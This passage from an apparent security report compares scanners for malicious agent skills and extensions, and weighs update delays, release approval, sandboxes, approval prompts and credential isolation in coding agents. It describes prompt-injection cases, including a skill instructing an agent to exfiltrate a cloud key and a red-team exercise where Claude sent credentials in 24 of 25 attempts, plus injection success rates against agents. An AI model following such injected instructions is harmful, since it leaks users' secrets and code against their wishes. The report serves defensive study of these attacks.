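Scanners that use a language model to interpret the whole skill generally find most malicious skills but raise many false alarms. Snyk's scanner and VirusTotal raise few false alarms but miss most malicious skills. VirusTotal's precision may be overstated, because the researchers took their harmless skills from those that had passed ClawHub's screening, which uses VirusTotal according to Wang and colleagues. That screening may have already removed many of the skills that would have caused false alarms.

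### Why the scores differ between tests

MalSkills had the best overall score in its developers' own test, but its precision fell from 95% to 62% in Zhao and colleagues' test. The choice of language model probably explains part of the drop. Wang and colleagues reported F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of between 76% and 93% depending on the model. Zhao and colleagues used different models and got an average of 74%, just below that range.

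SCS also came first in its developers' own test, with an average F1 score of 86.9% against 82.9% for AI-Infra-Guard. But AI-Infra-Guard did badly with only one of the five models, GPT-OSS-120B, and both tools averaged about 87% over the other four. SCS's clearer advantages are that it worked about equally well with every model and had the models generate less than a quarter as much text.

About half the skills in each collection were malicious, so precision would normally be much lower in a real registry. Sentry's scanner had the highest F1 score in *MalSkillBench*, but it flagged 23% of the harmless skills (937 of 4,000). At that rate, the hypothetical registry would get about 23,400 false alarms while finding 157 malicious submissions.

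False-positive rates may be lower in practice than in benchmarks. Zhao and colleagues ran SCS on 66,157 skills from ClawHub. It flagged 2,473, and the researchers confirmed 627 as malicious after further tests and manual review. If the rest were harmless, the false-positive rate was about 3%, compared with about 24% in the benchmark. Similarly, when MalSkills scanned seven registries, reviewers did not confirm 220 of its alarms, or about 0.15% of the skills scanned, compared with a false-positive rate of 5% in its benchmark.

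A likely reason is that all three teams took many or all of their harmless samples from popular skills. These may be more likely than an average skill to install software, run commands or ask for access keys, which a scanner can easily mistake for an attack. *MalSkillBench* uses popular skills partly because they make a demanding test. A registry would still have to avoid blocking them, since they have the most users.

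In these large scans, 25% of the alarms from SCS and 65% of those from MalSkills were correct. The scans don't measure recall, because nobody examined the skills that the scanners had passed. Two publishers had uploaded 88% of the 627 malicious skills that Zhao and colleagues confirmed, so they represent far fewer than 627 different attacks.

### Hostile code and hostile text

*MalSkillBench* gives separate recall figures for skills with malicious code, skills with hostile text, and skills that need both for the attack to work:

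| Scanner | Code | Text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with a language model | 99.8% | 97.6% | 99.8% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 99.2% | 74.8% | 99.1% |
| Cisco, with a language model | 96.5% | 83.1% | 98.9% |
| Cisco, fixed rules only | 46.9% | 18.7% | 72.0% |

All four versions had the most trouble with text. In the paper's detailed results, Sentry's scanner caught 97.6% of the text attacks, which doesn't match the abstract's claim that the strongest detector "collapses" on prompt injection. That description fits some of the other scanners better.

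Text is harder to scan partly because harmless skills also specify an agent's role, rules and output. A scanner therefore has to judge whether an instruction serves the skill's stated purpose. Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in MalSkills, which missed eight of the 100 malicious skills, mainly ones whose documentation only implied their harmful intent.

*MalSkillBench* also tested five scanners for software packages and six defences against prompt injection. These tools, each built for only one half of the problem, did poorly. GuardDog, a package scanner, raised only 49 false alarms but caught just 15.4% of the malicious skills. Attention Tracker, a prompt-injection defence, caught all of them, but only because it flagged every skill in the collection, including all 4,000 harmless ones. Combining two such tools caught more attacks but raised more false alarms.

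The scanners' ranking also depended on whether the attacks were real or generated. VirusTotal caught 21.6% of all the malicious skills but 87.9% of the 703 real ones from ClawHub, because most of those delivered ordinary malware. It detected 99.3% of the skills that delivered malware, but only 9.1% of the 33 that stole credentials in other ways. AI-Infra-Guard's recall fell from 86.6% to 74.0% on the real skills.

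The real skills are a better guide to what attackers were uploading in early 2026, and the generated ones to how a scanner would handle attacks that are still rare. If attackers moved from code to text, the results for the full collection would become more relevant.

### Which submissions scanning can stop

The evidence that scanning works is strongest for malware that resembles known malware. VirusTotal caught nearly all of the real skills that delivered malware, and Zhao and colleagues used SCS to find hundreds of malicious skills from the same few publishers. But the researchers ran these tests after the main ClawHub campaign became public, when antivirus companies had had time to learn from it. The results therefore show that scanners can stop repeats of a campaign, but not that they would have stopped its first uploads. Registries also have to act on what they already know, as the copies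 of banned extensions in Google's store showed.

There is also good evidence that scanners that use language models can detect malicious code in skills. In *MalSkillBench*, the three such scanners in the table above caught 96.5% to 99.8% of it. They raise too many false alarms for a registry to block everything they flag, so people would need to review the results. The evidence is weaker for malicious text, because recall varied more between scanners and some of the test attacks may not have worked.

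Checks for imitated names and leaked secrets could stop many simple cases, but neither Microsoft nor the Eclipse Foundation has published results for these checks. Among the registries, Google has come closest to publishing a detection rate, with the 96.5% it reported in 2015.

There is no good evidence that scanning stops malicious updates from stolen accounts, such as the one to Nx Console, or sleeper plugins, whose first release may contain nothing harmful.

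## Update delays, release approval and removal

Scanners at two registries passed the malicious version of Nx Console, but a maintainer had it withdrawn within the hour. Other controls can limit the damage when scanning fails. Code editors can delay updates, publishers can require a second person to approve each release, and registries can remove bad extensions from users' computers.

### The two-hour delay in VS Code

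Microsoft added the two-hour wait before automatic extension updates to VS Code in version 1.123, released on 3 June 2026, 16 days after the Nx Console attack. During the wait, the extension's details page shows why the update is pending and when it will happen, according to The Hacker News (2026). Two weeks later, Microsoft let users choose the delay in hours and let administrators set one for a whole company.

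The delay doesn't apply when someone clicks the Update button or installs the extension for the first time. Updates from trusted publishers such as Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI also skip it. InfoQ's *VS Code 1.123 Adds Two-Hour Extension Update Delay* calls this exemption strange, because publishers with so many users are the most valuable accounts to steal. Large companies may guard their accounts better, but if an attacker did get into one, the malicious update would reach users without the delay.

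In *Adding VS Code extensions.autoUpdateDelay (minimumReleaseAge)*, a user, jsimecek, asked for VS Code's new update delay in Cursor and was told that Cursor already had a similar setting, which team administrators or individual users could switch on. Cursor's setting covers first installations as well as updates, which closes one of the gaps in VS Code's delay. But it is off by default, according to *An 11-hour wait would have stopped the Claude Code extension backdoor* (Heaton, 2026).

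Tools that install software packages have similar settings, often with much longer waits. InfoQ lists npm, pnpm, Yarn and Bun for JavaScript, Bundler for Ruby, and pip for Python, where teams can block packages less than seven days old.

### Would a delay have stopped past attacks?

A delay can stop a malicious update only if someone withdraws the update before the wait ends. This table compares two possible delays with the time that each malicious version was available:

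| Incident | Time available | Two-hour delay | 24-hour delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nx Console, Microsoft's Marketplace | 18 minutes | Long enough | Long enough |
| Nx Console, Open VSX | 36 minutes | Long enough | Long enough |
| Claude Code, Cursor's marketplace | About 11 hours | Too short | Probably long enough |
| Amazon Q 1.84.0 | Several days | Too short | Too short |

These results come from calculations about timing rather than a trial, and they assume people would have found the malicious versions just as quickly if fewer users had installed them.

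That assumption is reasonable for Nx Console, because the maintainer noticed an email about the upload, which would have arrived whether or not anyone installed the extension. A two-hour delay would probably have prevented most of the roughly 6,000 activations if they came from automatic updates, as seems likely from the numbers. It would not have protected anyone who installed Nx Console for the first time while the malicious version was available.

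The benefit of a delay is less certain in the Cursor case. Phorion, an outside security company, reported finding the backdoor, as Hall (2026) describes in *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise*. Phorion sells software that monitors computers for suspicious activity. If it found the backdoor because a customer's computer had run the extension, a delay on every computer might also have delayed the discovery.

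Heaton argues that any delay above about 12 hours would have protected Cursor users. But Heaton wrote this two days before Cursor revealed that the attacker had placed the altered files directly in its cache. Cursor's delay starts when a version is published. If the attacker replaced the files of a version that Anthropic had already released, the wait might have started before the tampering and ended while the malicious copy was still available. Heaton also suggests approving only specific version numbers of important extensions, but this doesn't help if someone has changed the file behind an approved version number.

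InfoQ cites research that found a seven-day delay would have stopped eight of ten attacks on software packages. This is another timing calculation, and the sample is small. It is also weak evidence about malware that goes unnoticed for longer. InfoQ describes an attacker who bought more than 30 WordPress plugins, added a backdoor, and waited eight months to use it, long after a seven-day delay would have ended.

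Developers quoted by InfoQ disagreed about whether two hours is enough. One pointed out that automated scanners, which start checking a package as soon as it appears, find most malicious packages. But a person still has to confirm what they flag, which can take longer than two hours. Another suggested releasing each update to 5% of users at first and to the rest over several days. An early user could then still notice a problem, but the first 5% would be at more risk.

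Longer delays also hold back security fixes. Heaton thinks waiting a day has almost no downside, which is probably right for most updates. But when an update fixes a flaw that attackers are already using, users should install it manually instead of waiting.

### Nx's seven-day delay

A seven-day delay on installing new package versions should have protected the contributor whose GitHub token was stolen a week before the Nx Console attack. But the project specified pnpm 10.14, which silently ignored the delay setting because pnpm supports it only from version 10.16. Hsu therefore recommends an automated check that stops the build if pnpm is too old.

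A one-hour waiting period would not have blocked the malicious TanStack package, which was already 77 minutes old when it was installed, although Hsu says that any waiting period would have. Two hours might not have been enough either, because the contributor's computer ran the installation again at 21:34, eight minutes after the package turned two hours old. A one-day wait would have given the contributor time to hear about the compromise, which became public less than five hours after the malicious packages appeared.

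Other settings can fail in the same way. The device-management company Swif warns that versions of VS Code before 1.125 may ignore the setting for a longer update delay. A company that sets a 24-hour delay could have some computers that wait two hours and others, on even older versions, that don't wait at all.

In November 2026, Microsoft fixed a related fault in VS Code's controls on MCP servers. Companies can limit employees to servers from an approved registry. But if VS Code failed to refresh this policy, for example after a network error, it dropped the restriction until the next successful refresh. According to Releasebot's *Visual Studio Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces Microsoft's announcement, VS Code now keeps the last policy it received. Administrators can check whether a control works on every machine by trying to install something it should block, since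 a settings page doesn't show this.

### Approving and publishing a release

Requiring a second person to approve each release would have stopped the Nx Console attack at its last step. The attacker could still have stolen the contributor's token and explored Nx's repositories, but could not have published the extension alone. Nx began adding an approval step on the evening of the attack, and the person who starts a release can no longer approve it.

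Release approval works only if there is no way to publish without it. Wiz examined leaked secrets and found that some publishers keep a long-lived publishing token in a settings file. An attacker who finds such a token can upload a new version without approval.

Short-lived credentials address this problem. The publisher tells the registry which automated build system may release its software, instead of storing a permanent token. For each release, the build system proves its identity and receives a token that soon expires. The publisher then has no permanent token that could leak, as happened before GlassWorm's first wave, or that it could forget to cancel, as happened at Cline. After the attack, Nx switched its other publishing repositories to npm's version of this method and required approval there too.

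TanStack was using short-lived credentials when it was compromised. The attackers ran code inside its build system and took a temporary token from it. Short-lived credentials protect against stolen tokens, but not against an attacker who controls the system that can request them.

A notification can shorten how long users are exposed to a malicious release, as Microsoft's email to Nx did, but it can't prevent the release. Hsu admits that noticing the email was partly luck, since it was routine and easy to overlook. A user also reported the unexpected version on GitHub while it was still available, but nobody at Nx saw the report in time.

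An email and a delay work much better together. With VS Code's current delay, the maintainer would have had almost two hours after the email to withdraw the version before any automatic updates began.

Neither an approval step nor an email to the publisher would have helped in the Cursor case, because the attacker bypassed Anthropic.

### What signatures and badges prove

VS Code checks a signature at installation to confirm that a file came unchanged from Microsoft's Marketplace, but this check can't confirm that an authorized person uploaded the file. The attacker uploaded Nx Console 18.95.0 through a contributor's account, so the Marketplace would have signed it like any other release. An attacker who took over the registry's signing system could get a valid signature for any file. Signature verification is optional in Cursor, so users who haven't turned it on may lack even this protection.

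A signature from the publisher would protect more of the path between publisher and user. Anthropic, for example, could sign Claude Code with its own key before uploading it, and an editor that checked for that signature would reject a copy altered in any registry or cache. In June 2025, Microsoft listed publisher signing as a possible future project. Microsoft would require it for its own extensions and offer signing tools to other publishers.

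Even then, the publisher would have to keep the signing key separate from its other credentials. If an automated build system holds both the key and the permission to publish, an attacker who breaks into it gets both. The malicious TanStack packages carried valid proof of origin for a similar reason.

The verified-publisher badge offers less protection against a stolen account, because it is based on the publisher's past and appears on every new version, whoever uploaded it. VS Code's prompt to trust a publisher has the same limit, because it appears only at the first installation. According to Microsoft's security guide, when Microsoft introduced the prompt, it automatically trusted the publishers of extensions that users already had.

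### Forced removal and what it leaves behind

If a publisher withdraws a malicious version, new users can no longer download it, but people who already have it keep it. Microsoft can use its block list to make VS Code uninstall existing copies and refuse new ones. Microsoft may also block a legitimate extension because it depends on vulnerable software.

Microsoft's block list protects people who use VS Code with its Marketplace. Cursor and Open VSX keep their own lists, so one registry may block an extension while another still offers it, as happened with malicious extensions in the Chrome and Edge stores. Open VSX blocks extensions by name and publisher, which can also hinder the real owner, as in the three cases Gooding described.

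Uninstalling an extension doesn't undo what its code has already done. The malicious versions of Nx Console and Claude Code both left behind programs that could restart after a reboot even if the extension was gone. On Linux, the malware in Nx Console also tried to get lasting administrator rights.

Cursor published clean-up scripts that remove what the altered Claude Code extension left behind and report an error if anything remains. It also told affected users to replace their passwords and keys from a different, trusted computer. A program left on the infected machine could capture the new credentials too. For Nx Console, Hsu advised users to consider wiping the computer completely.

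Automatic removal can also make an infection harder to notice. Someone who checks for Nx Console 18.95.0 may find only a later, clean version, even if the malicious one ran earlier. Nx therefore published a list of files and programs to look for. A company that relies on VS Code to uninstall a malicious extension still needs to know which computers ran it.

### Removing and updating skills

Skills are much harder to recall than extensions. To recall a skill, an agent would have to compare the copies on the user's computer with a list of malicious skills, but copied skills often have no unique name or version to match. Update delays are also hard to apply to skills, because a copied folder may not show when its author released it.

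Most known removals from skill registries have consisted of deleting the listing, and one attacker on ClawHub responded by publishing the same skill again under a new name. Some registries only link to skills stored on GitHub, so deleting the listing may leave the original in place. Deletion protects people who haven't found the skill yet, but doesn't affect copies already in use.

Companies have better options if they control what their staff can install. In *Controlling Plugins*, a thread on Cursor's support forum, the advice for agent plugins is to approve specific ones from the public marketplace or set up a private marketplace that draws on a GitHub repository the company manages. If someone reviews every change to that repository, the private marketplace can also serve as an update delay.

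VS Code offers similar controls for MCP servers. Since version 1.145, a company's list of approved servers has taken priority over its registry restriction, so a server that isn't on the list can't run even if it is in the registry. A separate list of banned servers overrides both. Microsoft recommends identifying approved servers by their web address or the command that starts them, because a server's author chooses its name and could copy a trusted server's name to get a hostile one approved. These rules apply only to servers that VS Code itself starts. An agent that runs through VS Code's Agent Host may have other servers that the list doesn't cover.

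## Permissions, sandboxes and credential limits

Some malicious extensions and skills will get past every delay and review and reach a developer's computer. Permissions and sandboxes can then limit what the malicious code reaches, and it can't steal credentials that are kept off the computer. Most public information about these controls comes from their makers' documentation, which describes how they are meant to work. Few companies have published tests of how much harm their controls prevent.

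### Browser permissions

Chrome warns users at installation about an extension's broadest permissions, such as access to their data on every website. If an update adds permissions that require a new warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts them. Users can also restrict many extensions to certain sites. Chrome's sandbox keeps ordinary extensions out of a developer's project folders.

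A malicious extension may need access only to web pages, though, because developers manage their code and cloud accounts on websites. Permissions also can't separate honest from dishonest uses of the same access, as with the email assistant Supersonic AI. An attacker who takes over an existing extension, as happened to Cyberhaven, gets all the access its users have already granted. All the users of Chrome malware in Hsu and colleagues' study had Chrome's permission system, although nobody knows how many more victims there would have been without it.

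### Workspace Trust

VS Code has no such permissions for extensions, but it does restrict projects. Until June 2026, it asked developers whether they trusted a new folder's authors as soon as they opened the folder, often before they had looked at any files. Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.126* (2026), released on 24 June, instead opens new folders in Restricted Mode, with a banner that lets the developer trust the folder later.

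According to Microsoft's *Workspace Trust*, Restricted Mode limits extensions, tasks and debugging. It also disables coding agents and blocks terminals by default, and it ignores some project settings, including ones that choose which program to run. Lin and colleagues exploited a setting of this kind in git-graph. The new default probably helps developers who used to click through the trust prompt, but Microsoft gives no figures on how many developers now leave a folder restricted.

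The protection ends once a developer trusts the folder. Visual Studio Magazine (2026) quotes a VS Code team member who argued that even if automatic tasks were off by default, "you'd still be vulnerable if you trust the workspace". Trust in a parent folder also extends to everything inside it. A developer who trusts Downloads would trust whatever arrives there later, much as in Forever Security's Codex case.

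A trust prompt is also useless if the software acts before the user answers. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three such flaws in Claude Code, reported between mid-2025 and January 2026. In the simplest case, opening a project could run a command from its settings file before the user saw the prompt. Claude Code now waits for the answer before it processes a project's settings.

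VS Code's Workspace Trust does not confine installed extensions. Extension authors declare in the manifest whether their extension can run in Restricted Mode, and in that mode VS Code disables extensions that don't declare support. This lets honest authors switch off risky functions in an unfamiliar project, but Microsoft warns that a malicious extension can ignore Restricted Mode and still run code.

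### Sandboxes in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor

Coding agents' sandboxes mostly apply to shell commands, the text commands agents use to run tests or install packages. The operating system limits which files and websites each command can reach, and the same limits apply to any program the command starts. These limits hold even if hostile text has fooled the model.

The default settings differ considerably. This table draws on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and Cursor's *Run Modes*:

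| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| On by default | No | Yes | Yes, in the recommended mode |
| Writing files | Project and a temporary folder | Project and temporary folders | Project and temporary folders |
| Reading outside the project | Allowed, including credential files | Not among the listed default limits | Allowed, including SSH keys |
| Network | No sites allowed in advance | Off | A built-in list of package registries and developer sites |

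Users can tighten these settings. Since 1 October 2026, Cursor has offered a mode in which the agent must ask before reading files outside the project. In the SSH folder, sandboxed commands in that mode can read only the list of known servers, not the keys, according to Cursor's *sandbox.json reference*. Claude Code has a similar setting and also lets users name individual credential files that commands may not read.

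All three products also stop sandboxed commands from changing certain settings files inside the project. This addresses one of the problems in IDEsaster, where an agent could change the settings that decide which programs start.

Claude Code's sandbox doesn't cover the agent's built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages, which follow separate permission rules. It also doesn't cover MCP servers on the developer's computer, which run with the developer's full access, so it would not restrict a malicious one. Developers can restrict these tools and servers too by running all of Claude Code inside a container or a broader sandbox. According to GitHub (2026), VS Code can run local MCP servers in their own sandbox on macOS and Linux.

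A sandbox can also be missing without the developer noticing. Claude Code's sandbox doesn't run directly on Windows, only in Windows Subsystem for Linux. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it by default, though an administrator can make Claude Code exit instead. Anthropic publishes a few test commands that show whether the sandbox's limits are working.

How well network limits work depends on what the permitted sites let people do. Anthropic describes a case in which hidden instructions in a file caused Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, to upload a user's documents to an attacker's account. The upload went to Anthropic's own service, which Cowork must contact to function. Anthropic fixed this by accepting only requests that carry the session's own login token. Its Claude Code documentation warns of a similar risk in allowing all of GitHub, which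 is on Cursor's default list of permitted sites.

In the August 2025 attack through the Nx packages, Gemini's default file limits stopped some of the malware's searches. This is the clearest evidence from a real attack that file limits reduce theft. Anthropic reports that its sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, but that figure measures convenience, not harm prevented.

### Approval prompts

Agents also ask for approval before risky actions, and AWS added such prompts to fix several of the flaws in Amazon Q and Kiro. The prompts work only if people read them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. A high rate is expected, since most of the requests are probably harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude submits for approval, which suggests they read plans more carefully.

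Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

To measure how well people review commands, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% for testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

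Anthropic then gave the same commands to its classifier, a model that reviews an agent's actions in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Human reviewers caught only six of the commands it missed, so 110 would have got past both.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer would at work. This makes the study better evidence that repeated prompts wear people down than of what share of attacks developers miss. Anthropic also published it to explain why the classifier was becoming the default. The article gives no false-positive rate, which matters because dangerous commands are rare. At one customer, Gusto, the classifier blocked something in about 10% of sessions.

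Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems flagged between May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting data from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those that used the classifier. This is the closest thing to a measured reduction in real harm, but users chose their own settings, and the two groups may have been doing different work. The study also covered all kinds of harmful actions, most of which probably involved no attacker.

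In July 2026, Trajectory Labs, a testing company commissioned by Anthropic, tried 72 prompt injections ten times each. None worked on three Claude models with the classifier on. But only 0.09% of attempts worked on Anthropic's latest models without added safeguards, so there were very few successful attacks for the classifier to stop.

The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are better evidence of what added controls can do. The attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when Codex had full access and 5.83% of the time in its Auto-review mode, a reduction of about 69%. That mode combines a sandbox with an automatic reviewer, and the published results don't separate their effects. The attacks reached the agents through a web browser, so the rates for malicious skills could differ.

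### Keeping credentials out of reach

A sandbox limits what a program can do with the credentials it finds. Developers can also leave fewer credentials for it to find, which matters because an attacker can use a stolen credential before anyone notices the theft and cancels it. The attacker who stole the Nx contributor's GitHub token was using it within about a minute.

According to Hsu, Nx no longer lets its developers use GitHub's command-line tool directly. They have to run it through a password manager, which supplies the token only to the command that needs it. This gives malware much less opportunity to steal the token but doesn't rule it out, because the malicious Nx Console could also take passwords from 1Password if it was unlocked. A token that expired within hours would have helped too, because the stolen one still worked four days later.

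Several agents now keep credentials away from the model and its commands:

- Codex's cloud version makes a project's secrets available while it installs software, then removes them before the agent starts.
- Claude Cowork runs the agent's code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer, and leaves the user's credentials outside it.
- Claude Code can give sandboxed commands a meaningless placeholder, and swap in the real credential only when a request goes to an approved site.

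A stolen placeholder would be useless to an attacker. But Claude Code protects only the credentials someone has listed. On macOS, it blocks access to a listed file instead of replacing its contents, so tools that need the file stop working. These descriptions explain how the features should work, and none of the three includes figures on thefts prevented.

### A skill that asks for a secret

Suppose a developer installs a skill for publishing websites. Its instructions tell the agent to read the developer's cloud key and send it to an outside server. The developer asks the agent to publish a site, and the model follows the skill. Four controls could still prevent the theft:

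| Control | Does it stop the theft? | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| File limits | Yes | They cover the key, and apply to the agent's own file tools as well as its commands |
| Network limits | Yes | The server isn't on the approved list, and the limits also cover web tools and MCP servers |
| Approval | Sometimes | The person or classifier recognises the danger |
| Absent credentials | Yes, for this key | The agent can't get the key from a file, a setting or an unlocked password manager |

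With default settings, the outcome in all three products would probably depend on approval. Claude Code's sandbox would be off, so a person or the classifier would have to stop the command. Codex would block the connection but could ask for permission to make it. Cursor's sandbox would also block a connection to an unlisted server, but the agent could ask to rerun the command outside the sandbox, and a classifier would approve or reject the request. A developer who wants to rely on file or network limits has to remove these exceptions, and all three products allow this to some extent.

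In February 2026, Anthropic ran an internal exercise that resembled this example. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that included, among ordinary setup steps, an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. The request looked like what the user wanted because the employee had submitted it, and Anthropic concluded that only file and network limits would have prevented this. A model might treat a malicious skill's text with more suspicion than a user's prompt, but the user did choose to install the skill, and the agents in Yang and colleagues' tests usually tried to run a malicious skill's harmful command.

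Removing the key would still leave the project's source code exposed, because the agent has to read it to do its job. An attacker could write a skill that requests the code instead of the key. Of the four controls, only network limits and approval would then help.

### An extension running beside the agent

Now suppose the developer installs a malicious colour theme instead of the skill, and the theme's code tries to steal the same key. The theme runs with the editor's access, and the agent's sandbox restricts only commands that the agent starts, so it doesn't stop the theme from reading the key and contacting the server.

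Even the strictest file and network limits on the agent therefore have no effect, and no approval prompt appears because the theme never sends the agent a request. The developer would be protected only if the key were absent.

The same is true when the malicious extension is itself a coding agent. The attacker who altered the Claude Code extension in October 2026 put the harmful code in the extension, outside any sandbox that Claude Code sets up for its commands. The limit that did help was the operating system's requirement for administrator rights.

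### Containers and remote machines

To restrict an editor extension, a developer has to isolate the extension itself. One way is to use a development container, a sealed-off environment that holds the project and its tools. VS Code runs many extensions inside the container, but it runs others, including themes, on the developer's own computer. Running the whole editor in a separate virtual machine isolates all of its extensions.

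In its comparison of isolation methods, Anthropic describes a virtual machine as the strongest because it has its own operating system kernel. Anything inside an isolated environment is still at risk. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs in a container with its own sandbox off, a malicious project can steal everything available there, including Codex's login. A container protects the rest of the computer, but the developer still has to decide which secrets to put inside and which sites it can contact.

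Convenience features can bring secrets back into a container. Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.149* lets developers reuse their Git credentials there without logging in again, but code in the container could then steal those credentials. Containers can also interfere with an agent's own sandbox. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* warns that the sandbox may need system features that the container lacks, and may then silently fall back to weaker protection.

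Isolation can also make attacks harder for companies to detect. Anthropic found that security software on the user's computer couldn't see what Cowork was doing inside its virtual machine. Administrators can collect logs afterwards, but these don't replace live monitoring. Forever Security's product stopped the attack on Codex because it was monitoring the customer's computer, and it might have missed the attack if Codex had been isolated in the same way.

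### Lists that a company can enforce

The other way to protect against a malicious extension is to stop it from running at all. Microsoft lets organisations choose which extensions their staff can use in VS Code. This would keep out most imitations and obscure themes. However, a company that had approved every version of Nx Console would still have allowed version 18.95.0. Approving each version separately would have kept it out, but someone would then have to review every update, including urgent security fixes.

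Companies can apply similar lists to MCP servers and agent plugins. A list of approved marketplaces works less well for skills, because a developer can copy a skill into a project as an ordinary folder. The agent's file and network limits matter more for skills, since they apply to the agent's commands no matter which skill the commands came from.

Central settings also offer less protection if users can change them. OpenAI lets administrators set requirements for Codex that users can't override, and Cursor's team policies take priority over settings on a developer's computer. In Claude Code, users can't undo an administrator's rule forbidding an action, but they can add to the list of files that sandboxed commands may read, according to the University of Vermont's guidance for its staff. Anthropic offers a separate setting that stops users from expanding that list.

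Some settings in a downloaded project can also loosen Claude Code's sandbox, unless an administrator has made the sandbox compulsory. Anthropic tightened these rules in version 2.1.285, so a company that relies on them has to check that its staff have updated.

OpenAI (2026) describes how it combines these controls for its own staff. Codex must run in a sandbox, can contact a short list of sites without asking, and keeps its login credentials in the operating system's protected store. OpenAI also logs what users asked for, what they approved and which connections the sandbox blocked. When security software raises an alarm, investigators can use these logs to work out whether the agent was doing its job, made a mistake, or did something that needs a closer look. OpenAI doesn't report how many attacks this setup has stopped.
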